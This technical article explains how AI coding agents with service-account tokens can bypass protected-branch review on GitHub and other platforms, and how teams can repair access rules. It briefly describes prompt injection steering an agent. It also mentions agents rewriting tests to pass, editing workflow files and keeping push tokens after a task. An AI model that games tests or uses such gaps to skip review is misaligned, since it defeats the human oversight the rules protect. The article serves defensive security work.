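# AI agents with service-account permission to push to protected branches: how access rules fail and how to repair them

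## Protected branches, roles and the accounts agents use

A protected branch is a line of development in a software project, usually the one called main, on which the hosting platform restricts who may make changes and how. Platforms such as GitHub and GitLab store a project's code and its history, and control which accounts may change them. The best-known rule requires a second person to review each change before it enters main. AI coding agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out programming work. An agent needs an account or a token to act on the platform, and teams sometimes exempt that account from review. An exempt agent can change main alone, and so can anyone who steers the agent or steals its token.

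### From commit to deployment

To correct the code that calculates sales tax, for example, a developer edits the files on a laptop and records the edit as a commit, a saved snapshot of the project with a message attached. The commit stays on the laptop until a push copies it to a branch on the hosting platform. Developers normally push unfinished work to a branch of its own and then open a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), a proposed change that others can review before it is merged.

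The push also starts a batch of automatic jobs, called continuous integration. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) lists typical ones: searching for leftover to-do notes, checking formatting, and testing whether the new code works and doesn't break the old code. Security scans are also common. GitHub says a single push can cause systems like these to read the code thousands more times, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (2026).

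Meanwhile, people review the proposal. An administrator on GitHub can require a set number of approvals from people with write permission, or approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for the changed files. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the platform records the state of the change when someone approves it, and an optional setting cancels the approval if a later push alters that state. Once the approvals and checks are complete, someone merges the pull request and its commits become part of main.

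By default, a new branch protection rule on GitHub blocks only deletion of the branch and force pushes, which overwrite its history. An administrator has to turn on the review requirement separately, so a protected branch can still accept unreviewed commits from anyone with write permission.

The last step is deployment, when the new version goes into service. GitHub writes in *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* that each push sets off tests, builds and scans, that the code deploys if it passes, and that manual deployment is increasingly rare. GitHub describes habits here without counting teams, and it does not single out main. But teams usually build releases from main, and where main is connected directly to the live service, a commit there can reach users without any further human decision. Other teams have a person approve each release, which gives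 them a second chance to catch a bad commit. If nobody notices it, though, it will probably ship with the next release, because these teams generally build from main too.

### Roles, service accounts and separation of duties

Hosting platforms use role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to roles and roles to accounts. On GitHub, an account with write permission can push commits and approve other people's pull requests. Admin permission adds control over the repository, which holds a project's code and history. Organisations can also define custom roles, which can include a permission called "bypass branch protections". Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* notes that some enterprises restrict access further by letting only approved roles complete a merge into a protected branch.

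A service account is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Teams create them so that automated jobs don't depend on one person's access. For example, a nightly job that updates version numbers would fail if it used its author's token and the author lost access after leaving the company. On GitHub, a service account may be an ordinary user account that no person uses, or a GitHub App, which is a registered integration with its own permissions that an organisation installs on the repositories it chooses.

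Separation of duties means that no single party can both make a change and approve it. Accountants have long applied it to payments, where the clerk who enters an invoice does not sign the cheque. In software, it usually takes the form of a required review. GitHub also offers a stricter version, which requires someone other than the person who made the most recent push to approve it.

RBAC does not enforce separation of duties by itself. It determines what each account may do, and an administrator can correctly assign a role that lets its holder act without a second person's approval. By default, GitHub exempts administrators and roles with the bypass permission from a branch protection rule, though a setting can extend the rule to them.

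Suppose a team gives a release account admin permission because the account must change a repository setting once a week. Main requires one approving review, but the team has kept the default exemption for admins. The team later gives the account to a coding agent. The agent pushes a commit straight to main, and the server accepts it. In most cases like this, RBAC is enforcing the permissions the team granted, and those permissions let the agent skip the required review. The same thing happens if the team has put the account on a bypass list, the list of accounts exempt from a rule.

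### The credentials an agent may hold

An agent proves which account it is using by presenting a credential, which is a secret string or key. GitHub's reference list has nine kinds. The ones an agent is most likely to hold differ in the identity they represent, how long they last and how much access they give.

| Credential | Identity the server records | How long it lasts | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
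| Personal access token (classic) | The user account that created it | Until it expires or someone revokes it; GitHub removes it after a year without use | Every repository open to that account, within the chosen scopes |
| Personal access token (fine-grained) | The user account that created it | Up to a year, or no expiry | Repositories of one user or organisation, or a selection of them, with specific permissions |
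| Installation token | The GitHub App | 1 hour | Repositories in the app's installation, within the app's permissions |
| Job token | The automated job's run | Until the job ends, at most 6 hours on GitHub's own machines | The one repository that contains the job |
| Developer's own login, such as an SSH key | The developer | Until someone deletes the key, or a year without use | Every repository open to the developer |

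GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token's access is limited both by what its owner can do and by the scopes or permissions chosen for it. A token with an organisation-administration scope therefore cannot be used for administration unless its owner is an organisation owner. If a developer with admin permission creates a broad token and gives it to an agent, GitHub treats the agent's pushes as the developer's and applies the developer's exemptions. GitHub advises using these tokens only to act on one's own behalf, and using a GitHub App for organisations and long-lived integrations.

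An app's installation token is safer in some respects, but by default it carries every permission the app holds. Software that requests a token can ask for fewer. The job token in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, is also an installation token. When a team enables Actions, GitHub installs an app on the repository, then fetches a new token before each job begins.

A short token lifetime limits the damage from theft, since a stolen token soon stops working. It does much less to stop an agent from misusing a valid token, because the agent can push within seconds, well before an hour-long token expires.

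None of the limits in the table is specific to a branch. A fine-grained token can be restricted to writing the contents of one repository, but that permission covers main as well as the agent's working branch. GitHub's documentation includes a token template for updating code and opening a pull request, whose prefilled description begins "Write code and push it to main!" The template grants write permission for contents, pull requests and the workflow files that define automated jobs. Such a token is reasonable for an agent that is supposed to propose changes, but the rules on main and the exemptions from them determine whether the agent can also push directly to main without a pull request.

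The server checks the credential used for a push, so it treats a push from a careful engineer and one from a confused agent the same if they use the same token. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to touch main may well influence the agent, but the server does not receive that instruction and cannot enforce it.

### How an agent differs from a script

Automated scripts were pushing to repositories long before language models were. A script that raises a version number makes the same few calls every night, and anyone can read it to see what it will do with its access. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) write that conventional software has a sequence of calls fixed in code and keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence of actions while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with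 outside material.

An agent asked to fix a failing test might correct the code, rewrite the test so that it passes, or edit the workflow file that runs the test. The person who gave the task specified only the goal. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to one goal can involve different resources, and that permission for one route does not necessarily cover another. But a team has to issue the credential before anyone knows which route the agent will take. The easy choice is a credential broad enough for every route it might take, including some the team would have refused if asked.

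Agents also read text written by strangers, such as bug reports, comments on pull requests and the documentation of other people's libraries. Zhou and Zhang usefully distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that can authorise one. The agent can use a bug report to find the faulty function, but the report can't give it permission to skip review, however it is worded. The agent has to apply this distinction itself, and a deliberate attempt to make it fail is usually called prompt injection. If the agent does fail, the resulting push carries the same valid credential as any other.

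Scripts can also be exposed to untrusted material. A build job that tests a stranger's pull request runs that stranger's code, and teams had to guard against this well before agents arrived. But a patient reader can find where outside material enters a script and what it can affect, whereas any text an agent reads could influence any action its credential allows.

An agent can also keep push access longer than it needs it. When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the second may carry on after the first has changed its plan. If the second agent's token is still valid after the task ends, that agent can still push to the protected branch.

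For these reasons, an agent's good behaviour is weaker evidence than a script's. Zhou and Zhang argue that finishing a task does not prove an agent stayed within its authority, and that evaluators should also check which unauthorised effects remain possible. That seems the right standard for push access, because an agent that has opened a thousand pull requests without pushing to main may still hold a token that allows it to.

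### How many changes agents now start

Earlier coding assistants suggested lines or completed functions while a developer typed. According to Kumari, current agents take an instruction, change several files, run the tests and submit the result for review, and a developer can run several at once. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimated that 22 to 29 percent of them had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026, based on traces such as commits that list an agent as co-author.

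Use has grown quickly since. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual activity report, published on 28 October. Agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September. The September count was 110 million, about six times the March count. GitHub saw activity pick up around June, as models improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but it did not attribute the rise to any one cause. In the year to the end of September, the platform logged 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests.

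These totals cannot show how often agents bypass review. A direct push to main involves no pull request, so it isn't counted in the 40 percent. The gap between pushes and merges doesn't show it either, because one pull request often contains several pushes. ITmedia's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) adds that GitHub excluded spam, its own staff and identifiable bots, so it is unclear how much work by openly labelled service accounts the totals include.

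The figures show a change in the load on reviewers. ITmedia reports that 90 percent of the pull requests in which GitHub detected an agent merged within two weeks in September, up from 83 percent in February, while the rate for the rest stayed at about 86 percent. The merge rate alone cannot show whether the code improved or review became quicker and lighter. About 87 percent of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, against 79 percent of the others. The increase in volume is clearer. If 110 million was a little over 40 percent of September's pull requests, and a sixth of that was 17 percent of March's, then the monthly total rose from about 108 million to as many as 275 million in half a year. On a branch that requires review, someone must approve each pull request, and a team that cannot keep up has a reason to exempt its automated accounts.

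## How the platform decides whether to accept a push

An exemption for an agent takes effect when the hosting platform's server receives a push. The server compares the account, the branch and the new commits with the rules an administrator has set, then either adds the commits to the branch or leaves the branch as it was. GitHub may order its internal checks differently, but its documentation and outside tests fit this sequence:

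1. The server authenticates the credential and identifies the account behind it.
2. It checks that the account has write permission on the repository.
3. It finds the rules that match the branch's name.
4. It checks whether the account is exempt from any of those rules.
5. It accepts the push if the push satisfies every rule that still applies, and otherwise refuses it.

### Write permission and matching rules

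The security company SpecterOps makes BloodHound, a tool that maps which accounts can reach which resources. SpecterOps' *Computed Edges* describes how BloodHound works out who can push to a GitHub branch. Being on an exemption list never grants write access; it only changes which branches an account with write access can push to. An administrator who removes an agent's write access therefore stops its pushes, even if the agent is still on an exemption list.

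According to GitHub's *About custom repository roles*, an account with several roles has the sum of their permissions. If a team gives a service account read access to a repository, but the organisation gives its members write access by default, the account can write. Exemption permissions add up in the same way.

GitHub looks for matching rules in two systems, the older branch protection rules and the newer rulesets. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch. According to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*, a rule with the branch's exact name takes priority over a wildcard rule, and if two wildcard rules match, the older one applies. Suppose a team has a wildcard rule that lets only three people push to any branch, and later adds a rule for main that requires review. Only the new rule then applies to main, so pushes there are no longer limited to those three people.

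An asterisk in a GitHub branch pattern does not match a slash, so a rule for `*` covers a branch called `fix-tax` but not one called `agent/fix-tax`. Coding agents often put slashes in their branch names.

When the server refuses a push, the error message usually gives the reason. "Changes must be made through a pull request" and "You're not authorized to push" come from different kinds of rule. An administrator needs to know which kind stopped the push before changing anything.

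### Merge gates and push gates

A merge gate controls how a change must reach a branch, such as through a reviewed pull request. A push gate controls which accounts may push to the branch at all. SpecterOps' *Mitigating Controls* classes two GitHub settings as merge gates: required review, and the branch lock, which makes a branch read-only. It classes two others as push gates. One restricts pushes to a list of accounts, and the other stops accounts not on the list from creating branches whose names match the protection rule.

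A push has to satisfy both the branch's push restriction and its other requirements, such as review. If main requires review and restricts pushes to a release bot, the bot still can't push a commit straight to main. GitHub states that accounts on the push list still need a pull request where the branch requires one, and that failed status checks still stop them from merging.

GitHub has a separate permission for getting past each type of gate, and an organisation can add either one to a custom role. "Bypass branch protections", which SpecterOps writes as `bypass_branch_protection`, lets an account past merge gates. "Push commits to protected branches", or `push_protected_branch`, lets an account past push gates. GitHub (2022) introduced the bypass permission so that a team could exempt an account without making it an admin, and explained that branch protection rules still apply to holders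 of the push permission. A bot with only the push permission therefore can't push to main where main requires review, though an administrator could reasonably expect otherwise from the permission's name.

### What SpecterOps tested

SpecterOps checked these distinctions with 30 tests on live GitHub repositories. Each test combined an account's permissions with a branch's settings, and SpecterOps recorded whether GitHub accepted the push. The tests used branch protection rules, so the results below may not apply to rulesets.

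| Account's access | Required review | Branch lock | Push restriction | Blocked branch creation | Effect of "enforce for admins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write only | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | No exemption to remove |
| Write plus `bypass_branch_protection` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Removes the exemption |
| Write plus `push_protected_branch` | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | None |
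| Write plus both permissions | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Not tested |
| Admin | Not tested | Not tested | Accepted | Accepted | None on push gates |
| Write, on the rule's pull request bypass list | Accepted | Refused | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Write, on the rule's push list | Not tested | Not tested | Accepted | Not tested | Not tested |

Each of the two permissions lets an account through exactly the gates that the other doesn't. An account with both passed every gate SpecterOps tried, and SpecterOps describes the combination as equivalent to admin access. Because permissions add up, a service account could get one from each of two teams without anyone having decided to exempt it completely.

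A bot can also get `push_protected_branch` from a standard role. SpecterOps' *GH_PushProtectedBranch* lists the permission under both Admin and Maintain, and GitHub describes Maintain as suitable for project managers who don't need sensitive or destructive actions. If a team gives a bot Maintain so that it can manage repository settings, the bot can bypass a push restriction even if it isn't on the push list.

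GitHub's "enforce for admins" setting (`enforce_admins` in the API), which many teams use to try to close such gaps, restores only the merge gates. With the setting on, GitHub refused pushes from an account with `bypass_branch_protection` when the branch required review or was locked. However, an account with `push_protected_branch` still got past a push restriction, and an admin could still create a branch that the rules should have blocked.

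The layout of GitHub's settings form helps explain this. The checkbox labelled "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" comes after required review and the branch lock but before the push restriction, which it doesn't cover. SpecterOps warns that administrators commonly turn it on and assume it covers everything. The mistake matters most on a branch with a push restriction and no required review. If main requires review and the setting is on, a bot with `push_protected_branch` passes the push gate but fails the merge gate.

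### Gaps and conflicts in the results

GitHub's documentation covers some of the untested cases. Admins are exempt from required review by default, but turning on "enforce for admins" removes the exemption. An account on the push list still needs a pull request if the branch requires one.

It is less certain whether "enforce for admins" cancels exemptions granted through the pull request bypass list, which GitHub (2021) introduced partly for automated processes that change a repository. An administrator can use the list to let chosen accounts skip the pull request on one branch without exempting them across the repository. SpecterOps marks the setting's effect on the list as untested but likely, though its *GH_BypassPullRequestAllowances* states as fact that the setting cancels the exemption. This is probably right, since the list belongs to the review settings above the setting's checkbox.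 A team that relies on this should still test it with a harmless push from a listed account.

SpecterOps describes `push_protected_branch` as allowing direct commits without a pull request, but in its own test GitHub refused such a push when the branch required review. The test deserves more weight than the description, especially since it agrees with GitHub's 2022 explanation.

None of the 30 tests covered required status checks, the automated tests that must pass before a change can enter the branch, but SpecterOps' *GH_BypassBranchProtection* lists them among the requirements that the bypass permission lifts. Status checks are a weak substitute for review. Once they pass, GitHub allows a direct push if no other rule prevents it. Any account with write permission can also set the result of any check unless the administrator has named a particular app as its only accepted source, so a bot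 could mark its own work as passing.

When the team allowed force pushes, an account without push access still could not push to a locked or restricted branch, so the setting is not an exemption. But an agent with permission to edit the rules is effectively exempt, even if it is on no bypass list, because it can delete a rule and then push.

### New branches and repository secrets

Rules on main do not stop an account from creating another branch. A GitHub Actions workflow can start as soon as someone pushes it to a new branch, and its jobs can read secrets stored for the repository or that the organisation shares with it, such as a password for publishing packages. Required review does not prevent this, because the workflow can run without being merged. Attackers have used stolen tokens to plant workflows that steal secrets this way.

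SpecterOps tried five combinations of settings with an account that had ordinary write access:

| Required review | Push restriction | Blocked creation on `*` | Could the account create a branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | Yes |
| On | On | Off | Yes |
| On | On | On | No |
| Off | On | On | No |
| Off | Off | Requested, but GitHub turned it off | Yes |

Only a push restriction combined with a block on branch creation stopped the account. In the last test, GitHub accepted the request to block creation but silently turned the setting off again, because it depends on the push restriction. An administrator who configures rules with a script should therefore read the settings back.

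These tests measured only whether the account could create a branch, and the risk to secrets is inferred from how Actions works. SpecterOps also lists no test with a slash in the branch name, and under GitHub's matching rules a `*` pattern would not cover `agent/fix-tax`. To block every name, a team needs a pattern that matches across slashes, such as `**/*`, and should test it on names with and without a slash.

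Even a correct pattern doesn't stop admins, holders of `push_protected_branch`, or accounts on the pattern's push list from creating branches. An agent normally needs a working branch before it can open a pull request, but if the team adds the agent to the push list so that it can create one, the agent can again add a workflow to that branch.

A narrower option is to restrict changes to workflow files. Changing them requires a separate permission, which a team can leave out of an agent's token. A team could also use a GitHub push ruleset to block any push that changes files in the workflow folder, whatever the branch. Push rulesets are available only for private and internal repositories. SpecterOps did not test either option.

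### How rulesets combine

Rulesets remove the difficulty of working out which single rule applies. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that every active ruleset matching a branch applies to it, along with any matching branch protection rule. If these rules set different versions of the same requirement, the strictest version applies. In GitHub's example, a ruleset requires signed commits and three reviews, while a branch protection rule on the same branch requires a linear history and two reviews. The branch therefore requires signed commits, a linear history and three reviews.

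A repository can have up to 75 rulesets of its own, and an organisation can set another 75. Anyone who can read the repository can view its active rulesets, so an auditor can check them without admin access. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes a request that returns every active rule for a branch name, even if the branch does not exist yet. A team can use this request to check which rules would apply to a branch such as agent/fix-tax before an agent creates it.

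In GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, "restrict updates" and "restrict creations" act as push gates, and "require a pull request before merging" acts as a merge gate. A required pull request needs no approval unless the administrator also sets a number of approvals. If that number is zero and no other rule blocks the merge, a bot with write access can open and merge its own pull request.

Each ruleset has one bypass list, and an account on that list is exempt from every rule in the ruleset. Suppose a ruleset restricts updates to main and also requires a reviewed pull request. If a team adds its release bot to the bypass list so that the bot can update main, the bot also becomes exempt from review. With a branch protection rule, the team could have put the bot on the push list and kept the review requirement. To get the same result with rulesets, the team can put the push restriction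 and the review requirement in separate rulesets and exempt the bot only from the push restriction.

GitHub's *Automatically migrate branch protection rules to repository rulesets* (2026) announced a tool that converts required reviews, status checks and push restrictions into equivalent rules. After a conversion, an administrator should check which accounts are on each new bypass list and which rules share that list.

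Admins are not automatically exempt from a ruleset. According to GitHub, an admin who is not authorised to bypass a ruleset can't rename the default branch while the ruleset blocks force pushes. But repository admins can edit the repository's own rulesets. An organisation's ruleset protects a branch more firmly, because an exemption from a repository ruleset does not apply to it. Since May 2026, repository admins have been able to rename a branch covered by an organisation's ruleset, but only if every organisation-level and enterprise-level rule that applied to the old name also applies to the new one.

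### Bypass modes

A bypass list can include teams, GitHub Apps and entire roles. Adding the write role would exempt every account that holds it, including any coding agent with that role. GitHub (2026) made narrower exemptions easier by letting administrators add individual users to a repository ruleset's bypass list. Previously, administrators who wanted to exempt one service account had to create a dedicated team or role for it.

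Each entry on the list also has a mode. In "always" mode, the account can push directly to the branch despite the rules, but GitHub still evaluates the ruleset and records that the account bypassed it.

In "pull requests only" mode, GitHub refuses the account's direct pushes, so the account has to open a pull request. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* adds that the account can then choose to bypass the protections and merge that pull request. The bot can therefore merge its own changes without any approval. The mode leaves a pull request and an audit log entry for people to inspect afterwards.

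"Exempt" is the newest mode. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends it for trusted, high-volume automation and for migrations. GitHub's *Setting ruleset bypasses for repository migrations* explains that, unlike with "always", GitHub does not evaluate the ruleset at all for an exempt account. Both modes let an agent push straight to main, but "exempt" does not produce the prominent audit signals of an ordinary bypass. This makes it a poor choice for an agent whose actions nobody can predict in full, unless the checks themselves are causing a problem.

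Mergify is a service that tests pull requests in a queue and merges them. According to its *GitHub Rulesets Compatibility*, any bypass mode lets it merge a pull request, but two of its merge methods instead move main directly to commits it has already tested, which GitHub treats as a push. A ruleset that requires a pull request therefore blocks the update if Mergify's bypass mode is "pull requests only" and allows it if the mode is "always" or "exempt".

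Mergify recommends "exempt" on every ruleset that covers the branches it handles. It then applies many of the rules itself, by reading them from GitHub and waiting until a pull request meets them. But it ignores some rules, including restrictions on file paths and required code-scanning results, and because Mergify is exempt, GitHub does not apply these to its merges either. Mergify also does not check that someone has approved the most recent push if the ruleset requires that approval but requires no approving reviews. Even when an exempt app checks rules carefully, as Mergify mostly does, the team depends on the app's code to enforce rules that GitHub would otherwise enforce.

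### One bot under four configurations

Suppose a bot with write access and no other role tries to push a version number update directly to main. In all four configurations, main requires a pull request with one approval. "Restricted pushes" means that only listed accounts may push.

| Configuration | Direct push to main | Can the bot change main without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection rule, no exemption | Refused | No |
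| Branch protection rule with restricted pushes, bot on the push list | Refused | No |
| Ruleset, bot on the bypass list for pull requests only | Refused | Yes, by merging its own pull request |
| Ruleset, bot on the bypass list in "always" mode | Accepted | Yes, by pushing |

If the bot has no exemption from the merge gate, the platform rejects its push even though its credential is valid and it has write permission. The bot can still push the commit to another branch and open a pull request, which someone else then has to approve. Most coding agents need no more access than this.

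Adding the bot to a push list doesn't let it push directly to main, because it passes the push gate but the merge gate still stops it. An administrator who sees the refusal may conclude that the bot needs more access and add it to the pull request bypass list too. The bot would then pass both gates and could push unreviewed commits to main.

The "pull requests only" configuration is the easiest to misjudge because the platform still rejects a direct push from the bot, just as it would with no exemption. To find the difference, an administrator has to open a pull request from the bot's account and try to merge it without approval.

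In "always" mode, the direct push succeeds. It would fail if the organisation had a second ruleset requiring review on main and the bot were not on that ruleset's bypass list. For this reason, Mintlify, which makes a documentation tool, tells customers to add its app in "always" mode to every ruleset that covers the branch they deploy from. A team can use the same behaviour to stop agents from pushing unreviewed changes, by keeping the review requirement in an organisation ruleset with no agents on its bypass list.

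### GitLab, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket

GitLab keeps two lists for each protected branch, "Allowed to merge" and "Allowed to push and merge". An account that appears only on the merge list has to use a merge request, while one on the push list can also change the branch directly. GitLab's *Protected branches* shows that an administrator can prevent all direct pushes by setting the push list to "No one" while leaving developers and maintainers on the merge list. A separate setting controls how many people must approve a merge request.

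The lists contain roles, and only GitLab's paid tiers let administrators add individual users or groups. On the free tier, a team that wants one service account to push directly might add the account's role, which also lets everyone else with that role push. Administrators can also add deploy keys, which are SSH keys registered with a project, to the push list as a narrower exemption.

GitLab also differs from GitHub in that adding a rule can loosen the restrictions on a branch, whereas adding a GitHub ruleset can only tighten them. According to *Protected Branch name precedence over wildcard*, an entry in GitLab's issue tracker, the more permissive rule applies when a wildcard rule and an exact rule both match a branch. If a team closes the branch `release-v1` to direct pushes and later lets a bot push to every branch matching `release-v1*`, the bot can also push to `release-v1`.

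Azure DevOps, Microsoft's hosting platform, has separate bypass permissions for merging pull requests and for pushing directly to a branch. "Bypass policies when completing pull requests" lets an account merge a pull request that does not meet the branch's policies, much like GitHub's "pull requests only" mode. "Bypass policies when pushing" lets an account push directly to the branch. A bot that only needs to merge pull requests does not need the push permission, but either permission lets an account get around required review.

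Bitbucket's branch restrictions separately control who can push to a branch and who can merge into it through a pull request. A token's write scope does not override them, at least in the case Pau describes in *Bitbucket Pipelines cannot push to protected master branch using repository access token*, a post on the developer forum of Bitbucket's maker, Atlassian. Pau's release job used SSH for its pushes and also had a repository token with write scope. It could download the code, but Bitbucket refused its push of a new version number to the protected branch. Pau got the release working by having the script turn the branch restrictions off and then on again through Bitbucket's API, but did not consider this a valid permanent solution. While the restrictions are off, other accounts with write access may be able to push too.

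## How automation acquires exemptions

The script in Pau's release job had to write a new version number to a branch that refused its pushes, which is a common problem. Teams often solve it by giving the script a stronger credential or an exemption. They tend to add the agent later, either to the same job or by letting it use the same account. By then the exemption may be years old, and the person who sets up the agent may not know about it.

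### Why the built-in token fails

After a merge, a release job typically works out the next version number, writes it into a file and commits the file to main. pgruetter described such a job, run in GitHub Actions, in *Push to restricted master branch*, a thread on GitHub's community forum. The job worked in a simple test repository, but GitHub refused its push in the real one, where the master branch required an approving review and restricted who could push. pgruetter had seen advice to add the Actions bot to the list of accounts allowed to push, but that didn't work.

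Claerhout (2026) explains in *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* that the search box for the push list finds only apps that someone can install on a repository or organisation. The identity behind the job token is built into Actions, so it never appears in the results.

This limitation is inconvenient, but it improves security. Every workflow in a repository gets its job token from the same built-in identity, including a workflow a developer has just pushed to a new branch. If a team could add that identity to main's push list for its release job, every other job with write permission would also get past the push restriction.

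GitHub's default protection rule accepts ordinary pushes, but a release job that pushes with the job token fails once an administrator adds a requirement such as review or a push restriction. The documentation for semantic-release, a tool that automates version numbers and publishing, slightly overstates the problem by warning that the token can't be used on a protected branch.

Many release jobs don't need to commit the new version number. semantic-release's *Frequently Asked Questions* strongly recommends against it, partly because the release account may then need more access than the team would otherwise consider secure. The tool records each version as a tag, a label attached to a commit, and writes the number into the package just before publishing it, so the file on main can hold a placeholder such as `0.0.0-development`. If a release fails partway, a committed number may also not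 match the published package. The job does have to commit the new version in some cases, such as when users install the package directly from the repository.

### The stronger credential

A reply in pgruetter's thread recommended using an administrator's personal access token, stored as a repository secret. pgruetter reported that this worked, since by default neither of the branch's two rules applies to administrators.

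The reply also said that users with the Maintain role can always push to a protected branch. This is probably wrong for a branch like pgruetter's, because the role's push permission doesn't override the review requirement. A team that tries a Maintain account first will have its push rejected again, and may conclude that only an administrator's token will work.

Depending on its scopes, the administrator's token may be able to change the branch rules or write to other repositories, as well as update a version number. The semantic-release project advises against using such a token, because a workflow on an unprotected branch could read it and use it to bypass the protection on main. It accepts the practice only where every developer should have administrative power anyway and the branch rules are there as a reminder.

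Another forum thread, *How to let actions-user to push to the repo*, suggests choosing a user with write access, adding that user to the push list and giving the workflow the user's token. This exemption is narrower because the user doesn't have to be an administrator and any review requirement still applies. But the job still depends on one person's account, and other workflows may still be able to read the token.

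Claerhout prefers to give the exemption to a GitHub App, and the article's example shows how small that exemption can be. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping libraries up to date, opens pull requests, and a workflow approves the minor ones and asks GitHub to merge them when the checks pass. The job token worked for the approval, but the merge failed because GitHub treats a merge as a push and the branch restricted pushes. Claerhout's solution is to create an app with write permission for contents and pull requests, add it to the branch's push list, and use its short-lived token only for the merge step. The app still has to satisfy the review and status-check rules. GitHub has allowed apps with write permission for contents on push lists since 2019 (GitHub, 2019).

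The weak point is the app's private key, which Claerhout stores as a secret, just like a personal token. Anyone who can run a workflow that reads the key can use it to create new tokens, so the one-hour limit on each token offers little protection.

The same app couldn't do pgruetter's job either, because that job also needs an exemption from the merge gate. Findy Network's *Managing GitHub Branch Protections* (2024) describes such a setup, in which developers can change main only through pull requests that have passed a status check, while a releaser bot pushes version updates straight to main. This exemption is reasonable for a short, predictable script but would be a poor one for an agent.

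Teams also use stronger tokens so that their tests run. Events caused by the job token generally don't start other workflows, so a pull request opened with it used to go untested, and someone could merge it by accident. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced in June that these workflows can now run once a user with write access approves them. A team that adopted a personal token only to run these workflows could go back to the job token. Claerhout still lists starting workflows after a merge as an advantage of app tokens.

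### How the agent inherits the access

Suppose a team adds an agent to its release job to write the release notes. The agent only needs to read the recent commits and produce text. But the steps in a job share a working copy of the repository, and the standard step that downloads the code leaves its credential there by default so later steps can use it. If the team gave the download step an administrator's token, the agent can push to main as the administrator.

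The sample workflow in pgruetter's thread avoids this by turning the default off and passing the administrator's token only to the step that pushes, so an agent in another step would not receive it automatically. Someone rearranging the workflow could easily undo that protection, and it doesn't cover other workflows that can read the same secret.

A team can also give the agent the release bot's account, because its token already works and a new account might need approval from another department. The release bot is already on the bypass list, so nobody has to edit the list and nothing prompts an administrator to reconsider it. The list still shows the release bot's name, although an agent now uses the account instead of a script.

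Some stored tokens were originally created for an agent. According to the newsletter Main Branch, running Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, inside a workflow used to require creating a personal access token, storing it as a secret and remembering to replace it. GitHub no longer requires this token, but an old one keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. The harm it could do depends on the permissions its creator chose.

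### Exemptions that platforms and vendors suggest

Hosting platforms have built features for exempting automation from branch rules. When GitHub introduced the pull request bypass list in November 2021, its example was an automated process that changes a repository through the API. Such an exemption is reasonable because a process that makes the same routine edit several times a day would otherwise need a person to approve each one, and people who approve routine edits all day soon stop reading them. The list initially accepted only people and teams, so the automated process had to use a user account.

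GitHub next added a bypass permission for custom roles, which was meant to reduce the number of administrators. The illustration in GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022) shows a custom role that adds this permission to the Maintain role. Maintain already includes the push permission, so the custom role can bypass restrictions on both merging and pushing. An administrator who copied the illustration for a release bot would have given the bot an administrator's freedom on protected branches without giving it the admin role.

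In May 2026, after frequent requests, GitHub added the option to exempt a single account from a repository ruleset. This is safer than creating a group for one bot, because anyone who later joins the group also becomes exempt. But a single-account exemption is also quicker to create, through the settings page or the API, and it covers everything that uses the account. If a release script and a coding agent share an account, the administrator can't exempt one without the other.

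In *Allow commit on protected branch by pipline*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, an Azure DevOps user wanted a pipeline to raise a version number after each merge to main. The user recommends granting four permissions to the build service account, under which the pipeline runs: "Contribute", "Bypass policies when pushing", "Bypass policies when completing pull requests" and "Force push". They tried several answers and found that only this approach worked.

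The script in the post doesn't appear to need all four permissions. It commits one file and makes an ordinary push, so it only needs to contribute and, if the branch has policies, to bypass them when pushing. It never completes a pull request or rewrites history. Someone probably added permissions until the error went away, which is an understandable way to fix a broken release, but it lets any pipeline that runs under the account overwrite main's history. The sample also keeps the credential available to later steps because one of them has to push, so an agent added to that job would have it too.

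Mintlify's customers keep their documentation in a repository, and some want the pages to stay up to date without anyone having to merge each correction. Mintlify's *Configure automerge for GitHub Apps* therefore asks administrators to exempt its app from every ruleset on the deployment branch, including the organisation's. If even one ruleset lacks the exemption, the app opens a pull request but can't merge it. The guide also tells administrators to check afterwards that human contributors still need approval.

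Here an AI agent uses the exempt account from the beginning. According to Mintlify's *Automations overview*, the agent can start on a schedule, after a code change or when a message appears in a chosen Slack channel, and each automation can run up to 500 times a day. Some automations revise pages in response to reader feedback, so a stranger's comment can influence a change that reaches main without review.

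Customers can avoid granting this exemption by selecting "Require review" for a Mintlify automation, because the app then doesn't need to bypass the rules. Those who want automatic merging could first try GitHub's "pull requests only" bypass mode, which keeps direct pushes blocked. Mintlify asks for "always", but its guide doesn't explain why the narrower mode wouldn't be enough. The choice matters more if the documentation shares a repository with the product's code, because a ruleset's bypass list applies to the whole branch and the exemption would cover code changes too. On GitLab, automatic merging needs a connection with at least the Maintainer role on each project.

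### Copilot's exemption from commit signing

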